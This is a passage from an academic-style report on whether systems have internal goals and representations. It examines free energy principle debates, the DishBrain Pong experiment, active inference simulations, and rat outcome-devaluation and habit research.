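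They are right that idealisation does not imply instrumentalism. Their reply is less effective against Baltieri and colleagues, whose argument does not depend on the description being inexact. Near the steady state, the free energy equation for the governor is identical to the mechanical one, but the agent's expectation corresponds to nothing in the governor beyond what the mechanical equation already includes. A realist can still say that the description captures a real tendency to return to a steady state, but the reality of that tendency does not make the expectation an inner state.

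Friston, in *The Physics of ‘As If’*, says that the words "as if" refer to a mathematical equivalence that allows several interpretations. An astronomer can describe the moon's orbit exactly by treating the moon as a sphere, although anyone landing there needs to know about the craters. Similarly, he argues, the activity of large groups of neurons can be described exactly, at a suitable scale, as inference. This answers the complaint that the description is only approximate. But if the equivalence allows several interpretations, it cannot show which is correct, so a claim that the brain contains representations needs other evidence.

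### Do Markov blankets exist in the world?

Bruineberg and colleagues object that Friston and his followers treat the Markov blanket, originally a feature of scientists' models, as a part of the world. They compare Pearl's original concept to the contour lines on a map, which help people read the map but do not exist on the mountain. Later authors wrote about blankets as if they were physical features of the landscape, like rivers. Allen and Friston (2018), for example, describe a system's "boundary, known technically as a Markov blanket", and say that the system's existence depends on conserving it. Bruineberg and colleagues call the original concept a "Pearl blanket" and the new one a "Friston blanket".

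They trace the change to a simulation that Friston published in 2013, in which particles moved in a "primordial soup". Friston recorded which particles affected which others electrochemically, and labelled the eight most densely connected ones "internal". He then identified their Markov blanket and divided it into sensory and active states. On a plot, the blanket particles surrounded the internal ones, like a cell membrane.

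Bruineberg and colleagues point out that this result depended on many choices. The analysis counted electrochemical influences but ignored the mechanical forces also in the simulation. A different threshold for what counted as a connection would have produced a different network. The membrane-like appearance is also unsurprising, because the particles affected one another only at short range, so those connected to the inner group had to be close to it. Treating such a blanket as an organism's real boundary requires philosophical premises that do not follow from the mathematics.

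Kirchhoff and colleagues answer with a third possibility, that a scientist can use a blanket to represent a real boundary indirectly without believing that the boundary is a mathematical object. All models need interpreting, including a scale model of a bridge, and this does not make them arbitrary. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022) also objects to the sharp contrast between the two readings and proposes a continuum between them. These replies are reasonable for a cell, because biologists can identify its membrane without the mathematics. They help less when people want to use the blanket to determine where a mind ends, because then there is no independent boundary to check it against.

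Other commentators thought that Bruineberg and colleagues had conceded too much. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) argues that Friston blankets would not achieve what their supporters want even if one accepted them. According to *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022), an agent has to represent its own boundary as well as the world to learn what its actions cause, which places the blanket "in the eye of the beholder". On that proposal, the governor has no blanket of its own, because it does not represent the boundary between itself and the engine.

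### Organisms that change what they are

Many enactivists reject the alliance with the free energy principle altogether. Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and the cognitive scientist Randall Beer object that the principle does not adequately account for organisms' histories. To say which states are improbable for a system, one must first specify its variables and how they behave in the long run. This is easy for the governor, whose parts stay the same. But a caterpillar that becomes a butterfly acquires new ways of moving and feeding, and conditions that were once unusual for it become normal. The change also depends on what has already happened to it, so there may be no fixed pattern of states for it to return to.

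The philosopher Kathryn Nave argues that a theory built around stability misses the fact that an organism has to keep replacing its own materials through metabolism. The enactive idea of precariousness already distinguished organisms from rocks on these grounds. If the free energy principle describes rocks and bacteria equally well, then fitting its description cannot be what gives a bacterium a goal.

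Defenders have replies to both objections. Kirchhoff and colleagues say that scientists who assume a stable long-run pattern are making a modelling choice, not claiming that organisms return to exactly the same states. Friston and others have also reformulated the principle in terms of paths through time, so that it no longer requires a steady state. This helps with a system that never settles down, but it is less clear that it helps when the list of variables itself changes, as it does for the caterpillar. As for rocks, Kirchhoff and colleagues accept that the principle applies far beyond living things, and reply that wide scope does not make a theory false. That is correct, but it does not answer Nave's objection that the principle leaves out what is distinctive about life.

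### Is the description any use?

Steven Byrnes, who has a background in physics and has designed control systems, raises a more practical objection in *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle*. He calls the principle a tautology because it follows from the premise that a system maintains itself. He accepts that tautologies can be useful, as theorems in physics are, but says that every claim he has seen about the brain's algorithms is easier to explain without the principle.

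His main example is a thermostat, which one can describe as "predicting" a constant temperature and using the heater to make the prediction come true. He asks what would happen if the thermostat's spring were sticky, if two thermostats both had to call for heat before the heater came on, or if the heater could start only once an hour. Anyone who thinks of the thermostat as a feedback controller can answer quickly. With a sticky spring, for example, the temperature would swing further in each direction before the heater switched on or off. Someone who starts from the thermostat's "predictions" would probably have to write new equations.

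One reader replied that the same complaint would count against Hamiltonian mechanics, a way of writing the laws of motion that is general enough to apply to both atoms and stars. Byrnes answered that physicists who tried to avoid Hamiltonian mechanics would keep running into it in practical problems, whereas people who study the brain don't keep running into free energy. Another reader accepted that the principle is a tautology but denied that active inference is, because it makes specific claims about how agents choose actions.

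A longer published reply argued that a general framework is most useful for systems that nobody designed part by part, such as brains and trained networks, which control theory describes incompletely. Byrnes had also objected to treating perception and action as one process. He argued that the brain needs different algorithms for the two, because a failed prediction shows what one should have predicted but a failed action does not show what one should have done. The reply answered that the two algorithms still interact within one organism and are worth studying together as well as separately.

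Byrnes is clearly right about the governor. The ordinary equations give the engine's new speed under the heavier load, and the free energy description can give it only after the new angle is calculated from those equations. The reply is stronger for brains, whose equations nobody knows, but there the framework has to lead to predictions that simpler accounts don't provide.

Byrnes also distinguishes between implicit and explicit prediction, which matters more for the question of representation. A weather-forecasting computer predicts explicitly, in that it produces a signal now that is supposed to match something that happens later. He thinks the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, does this too. Someone who watches a ball fall expects it to bounce, and if it doesn't, they will expect something different next time. The governor "predicts" only implicitly, in the sense that its arms tend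 to return to a certain angle. If the valve came loose and the engine stopped responding, the arms would still rise and fall with the engine's speed, and nothing in the device would register that a prediction had failed.

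## Neurons in a dish that play Pong

Unlike the governor, a network of living neurons might register a failed prediction. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen et al., 2022) describes DishBrain, a system that connected cultured brain cells to a simplified version of Pong, the arcade game in which a player moves a paddle to return a bouncing ball. According to the free energy principle, neurons should act in ways that make their input less surprising, so Kagan and colleagues expected the cells to get better at returning the ball if every miss led to unpredictable stimulation.

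### Connecting the cells to the game

The researchers used cortical cells from mouse embryos and human cortical cells grown from stem cells. They spread up to a million cells over a chip with about 26,000 electrodes and recorded from 1,024 of them at a time. Eight electrodes in a "sensory" region signalled where the ball was. The ball's position relative to the paddle determined which electrode pulsed, and the pulses came faster as the ball approached, from 4 a second at the far wall to 40 a second at the paddle.

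Other electrodes recorded the cells' activity in two "motor" regions. The software moved the paddle up if the first region was more active and down if the second was. Cultures were rarely equally active in both, so the software rescaled the signals to stop the paddle from drifting in one direction. The software did not otherwise adapt to the cells, so better play had to come from changes in their firing.

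After a hit, all eight electrodes pulsed together 100 times a second for a tenth of a second, and play continued. After a miss, random electrodes pulsed at random moments for four seconds. After a further four-second pause, the ball started again in a random direction. The cells received no food or drug for a hit, and nobody stored a target position for the paddle.

### Did the cultures learn?

Kagan and colleagues compared 9 mouse and 11 human cultures with three controls. The first was a chip that held nutrient fluid but no cells. In the second, living cultures moved the paddle but received no information about the ball. In the third, random noise moved the paddle.

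The researchers compared the first 5 minutes of each 20-minute session with the last 15. The average number of hits per rally rose for the mouse and human cells but for none of the controls, and in the later period both kinds of culture did better than every control. The statistical evidence for the rise was strong (t = 6.15 for mouse cells and 10.44 for human cells), but t values don't measure how large the rise was. The rallies were short, and the researchers counted any with more than three hits as long. The human cultures also started out worse than the empty chips and the random paddle, so part of their gain was a recovery from a poor start. The cultures did not reliably keep what they had learned between sessions and seemed to start again in each new one.

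A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback after a miss. Some cultures received the random pulses as before. For others, the electrodes went silent for the same length of time, and the ball then restarted in a random direction. For a third group, the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle and carried on. Only the cultures that received random pulses improved significantly over time. In the last 15 minutes, the silence group did worse than the random-pulse group but better than the group without feedback. Information about the ball was therefore not enough for the cultures to improve, and their activity also had to affect their input.

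Later work compared the cultures with deep reinforcement learning, in which an artificial network learns from a numerical reward. *Biological Neurons vs Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that the cultures typically outperformed three standard algorithms given the same amount of time, and that the human cells improved most relative to their starting level. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025) makes a similar comparison. These studies suggest that the cultures learn quickly, although measuring relative improvement favours a group that starts badly. Both rely on DishBrain, so they are not independent checks on the original result.

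### Prediction or reinforcement?

The results fit the idea that the cells avoid unpredictable input, but the unpredictable pulses after a miss also had twice the voltage of the predictable ones after a hit and went on for 40 times as long. A cleaner test would use the same voltage, duration and number of pulses in both cases and vary only their regularity.

Kagan and colleagues also measured the entropy of the neurons' activity, which should rise when the input is surprising. Entropy was lower during play than at rest, and it rose after the random pulses, as they had predicted. But it rose even higher after silence, although the cells learned less from silence than from the pulses. They point out that entropy inside a culture need not match the entropy of its input, and they call their findings supportive but "not conclusive".

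The science blog The NESS (2022) offers a simpler explanation, that the cells fired at random and the predictable pulses reinforced whatever firing happened to move the paddle the right way. Kagan and colleagues similarly suggest that regular stimulation may stabilise the connections between neurons, while irregular stimulation disrupts them. They regard this as a possible mechanism by which the cells minimise free energy, so the two explanations may be compatible. But if strengthening and disrupting connections is enough to produce the learning, the cells do not have to predict anything.

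On either explanation, hitting the ball matters only because of the stimulation that follows. If the software delivered random pulses after a hit and regular ones after a miss, one would expect the paddle to start avoiding the ball. The outcome common to both setups would then be regular stimulation, which the programmers had chosen to deliver after hits in the original game. Kagan and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they describe the behaviour as "externally defined" and goal-directed.

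### Expected free energy

Variational free energy scores a system's estimate of what caused the observations it already has. To choose between plans, an agent also has to score observations it has not yet made, and active inference does this with expected free energy. For an agent that has already learned how hidden states produce observations, the expected free energy of a plan u is

G(u) = risk + ambiguity

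risk = Σ Q(o | u) ln [Q(o | u) / P(o)]

ambiguity = −Σ Q(o, s | u) ln Q(o | s)

o is an outcome the agent could observe, and s is the hidden state behind it. Q(o | u) is the probability of the outcome if the agent follows plan u, and P(o) is the probability the agent prefers it to have. Risk measures how far the predicted outcomes are from the preferred ones. Ambiguity is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if the agent knew the hidden state.

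The goal in this theory is P(o), a prior over outcomes. Like the expectation of comfortable water in the shower example, it has the same mathematical form as the agent's other expectations, and the theory has no separate reward.

Suppose an agent playing Pong prefers a hit with probability 0.9 and a miss with probability 0.1. One plan is predicted to produce a hit with probability 0.8, and another with probability 0.5. Their risks are

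0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.04

0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

The unit is the nat, which is used with natural logarithms. If the plans are equally ambiguous, the first has the lower expected free energy, so the agent chooses it. More exactly, the theory turns the scores into probabilities, here about 61 per cent for the first plan and 39 per cent for the second, and the agent can then take the more probable one.

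A prior over outcomes differs from an instruction to score as many hits as possible. A plan certain to hit would have a risk of ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11, which is worse than the first plan's 0.04 because its hit probability exceeds the preferred 90 per cent. The agent would always favour more hits only if its preferred probability were close to 1.

### Playing Pong without a preference for hits

In *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (2023; published in *Neural Computation* in 2025), Friston, Salvatori and colleagues used expected free energy to simulate the DishBrain experiment. The simulated agent received the game as a grid of 5 by 6 pixels, each on or off. After every miss, all 30 pixels received random input. Friston and colleagues gave the agent no preference for hits.

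The agent nevertheless learned to play because of the ambiguity term. If each of the 30 pixels is equally likely to be on or off after a miss, each contributes 0.69 nats of ambiguity, for a total of about 21. While the ball is in play, an agent that has learned the game can predict the pixels almost perfectly, so the ambiguity is close to zero. Plans that lead to a miss therefore score very badly. After about a minute of simulated time, the agent began to produce rallies, and the longest had seven hits.

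This simulated agent has no internal goal of hitting the ball, because none of its states specifies a hit. Its tendency to avoid ambiguity is built into how it scores every plan. It does have a model of the game, but Friston and colleagues supplied much of the structure, including a loop of 40 hidden states for the game and a second set of states that the agent could switch in three ways. The agent had to learn that these switches moved the paddle. The simulation shows that an agent with such a model would play roughly as the cultures did, but not that the cultures have such a model.

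### Reactive, sentient and intentional behaviour

Friston and colleagues use their simulations to distinguish three kinds of behaviour. Reactive behaviour responds to the present situation without anticipating the consequences. Thermostats behave this way, as do programs that look up the best action for each state in a table. Behaviour is "sentient", in their technical sense, if the agent chooses actions by predicting what it will observe as a result. Intentional behaviour also aims at a particular end state, which may be many steps away. They suggest that insects might be capable of sentient behaviour and mammals of intentional behaviour.

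They place the cultures in the sentient category, but the experiment is weak evidence for this, because a culture that had only acquired better reflexes would also hit the ball more often. The most suggestive observation is in a video caption, where Kagan and colleagues note that after a hit the paddle frequently moves to where the ball will return before the ball has reached the far wall. That looks like anticipation, but a fixed response to the ball's current position and speed could also put the paddle in the right place early. One way to distinguish the two would be to change the consequences of an action and see whether the behaviour changes before the cells have had any practice with the new ones. If the cells relied on reflexes, they would keep producing the old movements until new feedback changed those reflexes.

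Friston and colleagues also go too far in claiming that reinforcement learning cannot explain sentient or intentional behaviour. They contrast active inference mainly with "model-free" methods, which store a value for each action in each state, but they acknowledge that "model-based" methods choose actions after simulating possible futures. Their simulated agent could also be described as one that earns a reward for avoiding ambiguity. The distinction between reacting and predicting consequences is useful, but it is not the same as the distinction between reinforcement learning and active inference.

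### Planning backwards from an end state

For intentional behaviour, Friston and colleagues add a second kind of prior, which specifies the hidden state the agent will end up in. The agent then works backwards from that state, in a procedure they call inductive planning.

Suppose a mouse in the hall intends to reach the pantry. The pantry opens only into the kitchen, and the kitchen opens into the hall, which also leads to the cellar and a bedroom. Counting back from the pantry, the kitchen is one step away and the hall is two. The mouse's next move therefore has to take it to a room one step from the pantry, which rules out the cellar and the bedroom and leaves the kitchen. The theory adds a large penalty, H, to any plan that leads to a ruled-out state, and the agent chooses plans by G + H instead of G alone. It has to evaluate only the next move in detail, however far away the pantry is.

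Friston and colleagues tested this in three tasks. The first was a harder version of Pong, on a grid 8 pixels wide and 4 high, in which the paddle has to start moving earlier. The original agent managed rallies of at most four hits. An agent whose intended states were those in which the paddle meets the ball reached rallies of four to six hits within about a minute and played fluently after three minutes. Friston and colleagues never saw such sustained play in the living cultures, so they suggest the cultures may be sentient but not intentional. But the cultures could have played poorly for other reasons. For example, Kagan and colleagues mention that the electrical signals were coarse compared with the senses of even simple animals.

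In the second task, the agent moved through a maze of white and black squares and could detect only the colour of the square it was on. It first explored the maze for 256 steps, choosing the moves it would learn most from, and did not revisit squares until it had seen them all. Friston and colleagues then gave it a target location. When they set a mild preference for white squares, with odds of about 3 to 1, it took a short cut across a black square. When they raised the odds to about 55 to 1, it took a route of about 20 steps that avoided black squares.

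This agent has both an internal goal and a representation in the strict sense. The researchers can move the target without changing what the agent has learned about the maze. The agent uses its map to plan routes through squares it cannot currently detect, and the map would be wrong if someone rebuilt the maze. Unlike the robot Toto, it can also weigh reaching its destination against a preference about the route.

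The third task was a version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which the agent moved four coloured balls between three towers to produce a target arrangement, one of 360 possible. Friston and colleagues gave 100 problems to two agents that had already learned how the balls could move and that looked only one move ahead. The first agent preferred to observe the target arrangement, which made similar-looking arrangements somewhat attractive too. It solved problems of up to four moves but failed at longer ones, probably because they require moves that temporarily make the arrangement look less like the target. The second agent had the target as its intended end state and solved all 100 problems, including some that took eight moves or more.

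The comparison shows that an agent's performance depends on how it specifies its goal. A preference over observations can guide the agent towards a nearby target, much as a gradient guides a bacterium, but it can also lead it into dead ends. An agent that specifies an end state and knows the possible moves avoids them by working backwards from that state. But working backwards from a goal is an old technique in computer science, and its success in these tasks does not show that mammals use it.

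The definition of intentional behaviour is also very narrow. Friston and colleagues write that a baby "could not, by definition, act intentionally", because it lacks a precise model of hidden states, and they say the same of a neural network that nobody can interpret. But a network contains the same states whether or not anyone can interpret it. It seems better to leave open which mechanisms can produce intentional behaviour and look for a state that specifies the outcome.

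### The dispute over "sentience"

The title of the DishBrain paper provoked a letter from 30 researchers, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). They questioned the paper's central claim that a single layer of neurons can "display intelligent and sentient behavior", and argued that the negative reaction among scientists was legitimate. Other neuroscientists liked the experiment but played down its results. Tara Spires-Jones told the Science Media Centre (2022) that the dishes show simple circuit responses, though interesting and important ones.

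Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, replied that they had chosen the word "sentience" to make a more modest claim. Research on the free energy principle gives technical meanings to everyday words such as "surprise", and their original paper had similarly defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. They denied seeking media attention, but accepted that their introduction had left out some earlier research, and proposed that future papers include glossaries.

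The definition shows that they were not claiming the cells feel anything, but it is so broad that *E. coli*, with its adjustable receptors, meets it. A year later, Friston and colleagues, including Kagan, adopted a stronger definition, which requires an agent to predict the consequences of its actions. Many readers will have understood "sentience" in neither sense. As *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* explains, some people use the word for mere responsiveness and others for experiences that feel good or bad, which is a reason to avoid it.

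### Where do the preferences come from?

Another objection is that active inference assumes the preferences it ought to explain. Wolfgang Stegemann, in a comment on Brains' interview with Friston, *AI and Agency*, argues that the theory describes a system as if it wanted to fulfil its preferences but takes the origin of value and purpose for granted.

This is a fair description of most of the simulations. Friston and colleagues chose the target in the maze, the arrangement of the balls and the strength of the preference for white squares. They acknowledge that researchers usually write such priors into the program, but add that an agent can also learn them. For example, a higher level of the model could learn which end state to intend in which context. But this learning still needs some standard for judging one end state better than another.

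The first Pong simulation gives a better answer, because the agent's tendency to hit the ball followed from a more general tendency to avoid ambiguity, and the game made misses ambiguous. Supporters of the free energy principle explain why a system should avoid ambiguity by appealing to survival, as enactivists do for the bacterium. That is plausible for an animal whose unusual states tend to be dangerous, but less so for the cultures, whose survival did not depend on the game. Kagan and colleagues replaced half of the cultures' nutrient fluid every two days, and a miss led only to a few seconds of noise.

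## Rats that stop working for food they no longer want

Psychologists can make an animal dislike a food and then see whether it still works for that food, before it can learn from experience that the work now leads to something it dislikes. With rats, the question is usually whether a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects food and wants it, or because past food rewards have reinforced the movement. A similar test would help to show whether the neuron cultures that played Pong anticipated anything.

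Psychologists call a press of the first kind a goal-directed action and a press of the second kind a habit. This use of "goal-directed" is narrower than in the rest of this report, since a habit can also reliably reach the same outcome. In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for explaining an animal's action by its beliefs and desires. The action must depend on the animal's knowledge that the action causes the outcome, and on how much the animal currently wants that outcome. They defended these criteria against critics in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995).

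### Making the food unattractive

The standard test is outcome devaluation. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the first such experiment to use illness, which Adams and Dickinson published in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then gave one group pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. A second group received the same pellets and injections, but at separate times. After several pairings, the first group ate fewer pellets than the second. When both groups could then press the lever but received no food, the rats that had come to dislike the pellets pressed less.

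According to Edward Thorndike's law of effect, a reward strengthens the link between a situation and a response, and the animal need not remember what the reward was. Both groups had received the same rewards for pressing, and neither had ever become ill after a press, so if reward had only strengthened the response, they should have pressed equally. The test had to leave out food because pellets could have taught the first group on the spot that pressing now produced something nasty. *Stimulus control of habits* reports that rats with a well-practised response ignored the devaluation as long as no food came, but pressed less than the control rats once pellets followed their presses again.

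An illness might make a rat less active in general, so a result specific to one action is better evidence. Balleine and colleagues describe experiments in which Robert Rescorla trained rats to press a lever and pull a chain, one for pellets and the other for a sucrose solution. He then paired one of the foods with illness. When the rats could choose between the two actions, they did less of the one that had earned that food. Rescorla had changed the value of one outcome without removing the rats' ability to perform either action. This is good evidence for an internal goal, and there is no comparable evidence for *E. coli*.

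The value that controls pressing can also be out of date. In earlier experiments, Balleine and Dickinson let thirsty rats press for sucrose in one session and made them ill straight afterwards. The next time, the rats pressed as much as the controls unless they had tasted the sucrose again since. The rat has to taste the sucrose again to learn that it now dislikes it, which Balleine and colleagues call incentive learning. Rescorla's rats did not need a second taste, and the difference may depend on how close an action is to the food. In the 2005 experiments, rats performed two actions in sequence for sucrose. A single illness reduced only the second action, while tasting the sucrose again reduced only the first.

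### Breaking the link between pressing and food

Devaluation mainly tests whether the animal wants the outcome. To test whether it knows that pressing causes the outcome, experimenters change the link between the two. One can measure this link by

ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press)

Suppose a rat has a 5 per cent chance of a pellet in any second in which it presses, and none otherwise, so ΔP is 0.05. In a procedure called contingency degradation, the experimenter then gives the rat the same 5 per cent chance in every second, whether or not it presses. Food follows a press as often as before, so a theory on which food simply strengthens the preceding response does not predict that the rat will slow down. But ΔP is now zero, so a rat that is sensitive to the effect of its pressing should press less.

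The free pellets could also reduce pressing by keeping the rat busy at the food tray. An experimenter can check this by training two actions for two foods and then making only one of them free. If the rat knows what each action earns, it should mainly give up the action that earns the free food.

According to *Sustaining temporal attention prevents habit expression during operant learning in rats*, researchers call a response goal-directed if it is sensitive to either devaluation or degradation, and a habit if it is sensitive to neither. But the two tests may not measure the same ability, because a rat could know that pressing produces pellets and still be slow to notice that the pellets no longer depend on pressing.

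### When the same press becomes a habit

Adams later compared rats that had practised for different lengths of time. Moderately trained rats pressed less after devaluation, but rats with much more practice kept pressing. An observer who took the intentional stance would wrongly predict that the overtrained rats would also press less, because a rational agent would not keep working for pellets it disliked.

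A rat that keeps pressing a lever for devalued food can still dislike the food. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1*, rats whose lever pressing was insensitive to devaluation still made fewer visits to the food tray. We therefore have to ask whether a goal controls each action separately.

Practice alone does not seem to produce habits. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes rats that could earn pellets only while a 30-second tone was on. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewards, they still pressed the lever less when the pellets had lost their value. Without such a tone, rats can form a habit after about 360 rewards. Bouton and his colleagues then let some rats earn at least one pellet during every tone, while others earned pellets during only half of the tones. Both groups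 earned the same total number of rewards, but only the first group formed a habit.

Bouton suggests that rats pay less attention to what they are doing once the reward is predictable. He also reports that unexpected rewards or a move to a new place can make a habit sensitive to its outcome again. If so, the rat had kept its knowledge of the outcome, but the habit had prevented that knowledge from controlling its lever pressing.

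It is uncertain whether long training reliably produces habits. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that many studies found no habit even after extensive training. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that pressed for alcohol were still sensitive to devaluation after at least 100 sessions, although individual rats changed in different directions.

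The evidence from humans is weaker still. An early study found more habitual responding in people who had pressed keys for snacks on three days than in people who had done so on one. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failures to induce habits experimentally, including attempts to repeat that study. *The evaluation of devaluation* describes a version with money instead of food, which also found no effect of longer training. Some researchers think people in these experiments form habits so quickly that further practice adds nothing. *The evaluation of devaluation* suggests instead that the procedure often fails to make the reward unattractive. Someone who has eaten plenty of crisps may still want a few more, and would then keep pressing to get them rather than out of habit.

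This problem affects every study that infers a habit from the absence of a devaluation effect. That absence is much weaker evidence for a habit than a drop in pressing is for a goal. In *Chronic corticosterone administration induces negative valence and impairs positive valence behaviors*, for example, untreated mice responded less for a devalued food, while mice given a stress hormone showed no significant reduction. The paper concludes that the hormone impaired their sensitivity to devaluation, but the direct test of whether devaluation affected the two groups differently was not significant (p = 0.302).

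### Separating the two in the brain

Damage to particular brain regions can switch behaviour between goal-directed and habitual control. Killcross and Coutureau (2003), in *Coordination of actions and habits in the medial prefrontal cortex of rats*, damaged the prelimbic region, near the front of the rat's brain. Devaluation then had no effect on the rats' responding, even when they had trained only briefly. Tran-Tu-Yen, Marchand and colleagues (2009), in *Transient role of the rat prelimbic cortex in goal-directed behaviour*, summarise lesion studies that link the prelimbic region to associations between actions and outcomes, and the neighbouring infralimbic cortex to habits.

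Henry Yin, Bernard Balleine and others found a similar division in the striatum, a structure deeper in the brain. Damage to its dorsomedial part makes it harder to learn what an action produces, and it promotes habits even after little training. With practice, control of the action tends to pass to the dorsolateral part.

These results make it harder to treat the distinction between actions and habits as only a difference in how we describe a rat's behaviour, because an experimenter can remove the influence of the outcome's value and leave the rat able to press the lever. But the lesions do not show whether the prelimbic region stores the goal, helps the rat learn what the lever does, or passes on information that other regions store. Tran-Tu-Yen and colleagues describe its role as transient, which fits a role in learning better than permanent storage.

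### Chicks that chase their food away

Approaching food may not depend on knowing what approach achieves, even though it looks like the plainest case of acting for a goal. Heyes and Dickinson drew on an experiment from Hershberger's *An approach through the looking-glass* (1986). Hershberger put 40 young chicks, one at a time, in a narrow alley with a familiar food cup. Photocells tracked the chick, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction.

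For half of the chicks, the cup moved in the same direction as the chick and twice as far. If one of these chicks stood 50 centimetres from the cup and walked 10 centimetres towards it, the cup moved 20 centimetres away and the gap grew to 60. If the chick instead walked 50 centimetres away, the cup moved 100 and caught up with it. For the other chicks, the cup moved half as far as the chick did, so they could reach it by walking towards it.

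Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days. When the cup moved half as far as the chick, the chicks reached it within a minute on 94 per cent of trials if the visible surroundings moved too, and on 99 per cent if the cup moved alone. When it moved twice as far, they reached it on 22 and 35 per cent of trials respectively. Hershberger then switched the mechanism off, and all the groups succeeded on at least 96 per cent of trials. The unsuccessful chicks had therefore been able and willing to walk to food, but most had kept chasing the cup away.

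Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that a chick might keep believing that approach works if it gets food about 30 per cent of the time. Heyes and Dickinson replied with the example of a pigeon that had learned that a visual signal meant food was coming. Pecking at the signal cancelled the food, so the pigeon pecked, got nothing and eventually stopped. Once it stopped, food followed the signal again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. The food that restored the pecking came only when the pigeon had not pecked, so a belief that pecking produces food cannot explain the return.

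This is a strong argument about the pigeon, but the evidence from the chicks is less clear. When the cup moved alone, nine of the ten chicks at some point succeeded four times in a row from the farthest starting position. They headed for a piece of glittery tape that marked the meeting point, but later got worse because they turned towards the cup too soon. One chick whose whole surroundings moved succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials by sidestepping along the alley without looking at the cup. These chicks had learned a way to get the food, although seeing the cup could still make them chase it as before.

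Hershberger thought that a chick selects something it wants to see loom larger, and that its legs then respond automatically to the difference between what it wants to see and what it sees. He therefore did not conclude that the chicks lacked intentions. On this reading, the chick has an internal goal, so it would meet a version of the desire criterion, but it does not know what walking does, so it would fail the belief criterion. However, Hershberger did not devalue the food, so his experiment cannot show whether a chick that disliked the food would have stopped chasing it.

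### Stored values and calculated values

Reinforcement learning offers an explanation of how one animal could have both kinds of control. A "model-free" learner stores one number, Q, for each action in each situation and adjusts it after every attempt:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward received and α is the learning rate. If a pellet is worth 1 and follows one press in ten, Q settles at about 0.1. A "model-based" learner instead stores the probability of each outcome o separately from its current worth R(o), and calculates the value of pressing when it needs it:

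value of pressing = Σ P(o | press) R(o) = 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

Both learners will press. Suppose illness then changes a pellet's worth from 1 to −1. The model-based learner recalculates the value of pressing as −0.1 and stops. The model-free learner still has its stored value of 0.1, because it has no record that this value came from pellets. Unrewarded presses will gradually reduce the value, but they would do the same in a learner that had never been ill, so devaluation makes no difference to how much the model-free learner presses in the test.

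In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that the brain uses both methods and relies on whichever is more certain. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* puts more weight on time, since looking up a stored value is faster than calculating one. After long practice in a stable setting, the stored value is usually good enough, so calculating is no longer worth the delay. This fits Adams's result, but it doesn't show that every habit is a stored value. In Thorndike's theory, a habit is a link between a situation and a response and contains no estimate of reward.

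A third method, between these two, passes the devaluation test without planning. The learner stores a prediction of how often an action eventually leads to each outcome, and multiplies that prediction by the outcome's current value. Dayan called these predictions a "successor representation" in 1993. For a lever that produces pellets directly, the learner stores the same 0.1, and the lever's value changes to −0.1 after the illness, just as in the model-based calculation.

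A longer sequence can distinguish a rat that plans from one that relies on stored predictions. Suppose a rat learns that a lever opens a door to a room containing pellets. The experimenter then places the rat directly in the room, where it finds the pellets gone. A rat that works through the steps will press less, because it knows that the lever only leads to an empty room, but a rat that relies on a stored prediction will still expect pellets from the lever until it has gone through the sequence again. The original experiment can't distinguish the two, so it gives little support to the claim that rats plan. It does support the claim that they have an internal goal, because even a rat that relies on stored predictions must keep a separate record of what the food is worth.

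### Does the rat have beliefs and desires?

Associations might also explain the result without the rat having to reason that it ought to press. *Motivational sensitivity of outcome-response priming* discusses the associative-cybernetic model, which Dickinson helped to develop. In outline, the sight of the lever activates the tendency to press, which activates a memory of the pellet. This strengthens the tendency if the pellet has a good value and suppresses it if the value is bad. The model also includes links in the other direction, so thinking of the pellet can prompt the press.

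This account does not obviously compete with one based on beliefs and desires. One association carries information about what pressing produces, another carries the value of the product, and together they select the action, which is most of what the two criteria require. In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill describes the standard view that associations explain mere responses and only purposive actions need to be explained by reasons. He concludes that there are at least two kinds of purposive action, because no single model fits every case. If he is right, the rat's lever pressing could be purposive even if it works differently from a person's considered choice.

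Human beliefs have more uses, however. Someone who knows that a lever releases pellets can use this to feed a friend, jam the machine or win a bet. The devaluation test does not show that a rat can use its knowledge for anything except getting or avoiding pellets. Hurley argues in *Making sense of animals* that this kind of limitation does not rule out acting for reasons. On her view, animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality", where their reasons apply only in particular contexts, provided that they can make mistakes. This seems a fair description of the rat, and it implies less than the word "belief" usually does.

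Behaviour that looks more sophisticated than lever pressing does not necessarily support a stronger claim. *What can associative learning do for planning?* simulated experiments in which apes and ravens appeared to plan ahead, using a model of associative learning. The simulations reproduced the main patterns, so the experiments could not rule out associative learning as the explanation. Heyes and Dickinson argue that an animal's inherited responses will usually look sensible in the surroundings where they evolved, and that only unusual arrangements, such as a food cup that moves away as the animal approaches, show whether the animal is sensitive to the effects of its actions.

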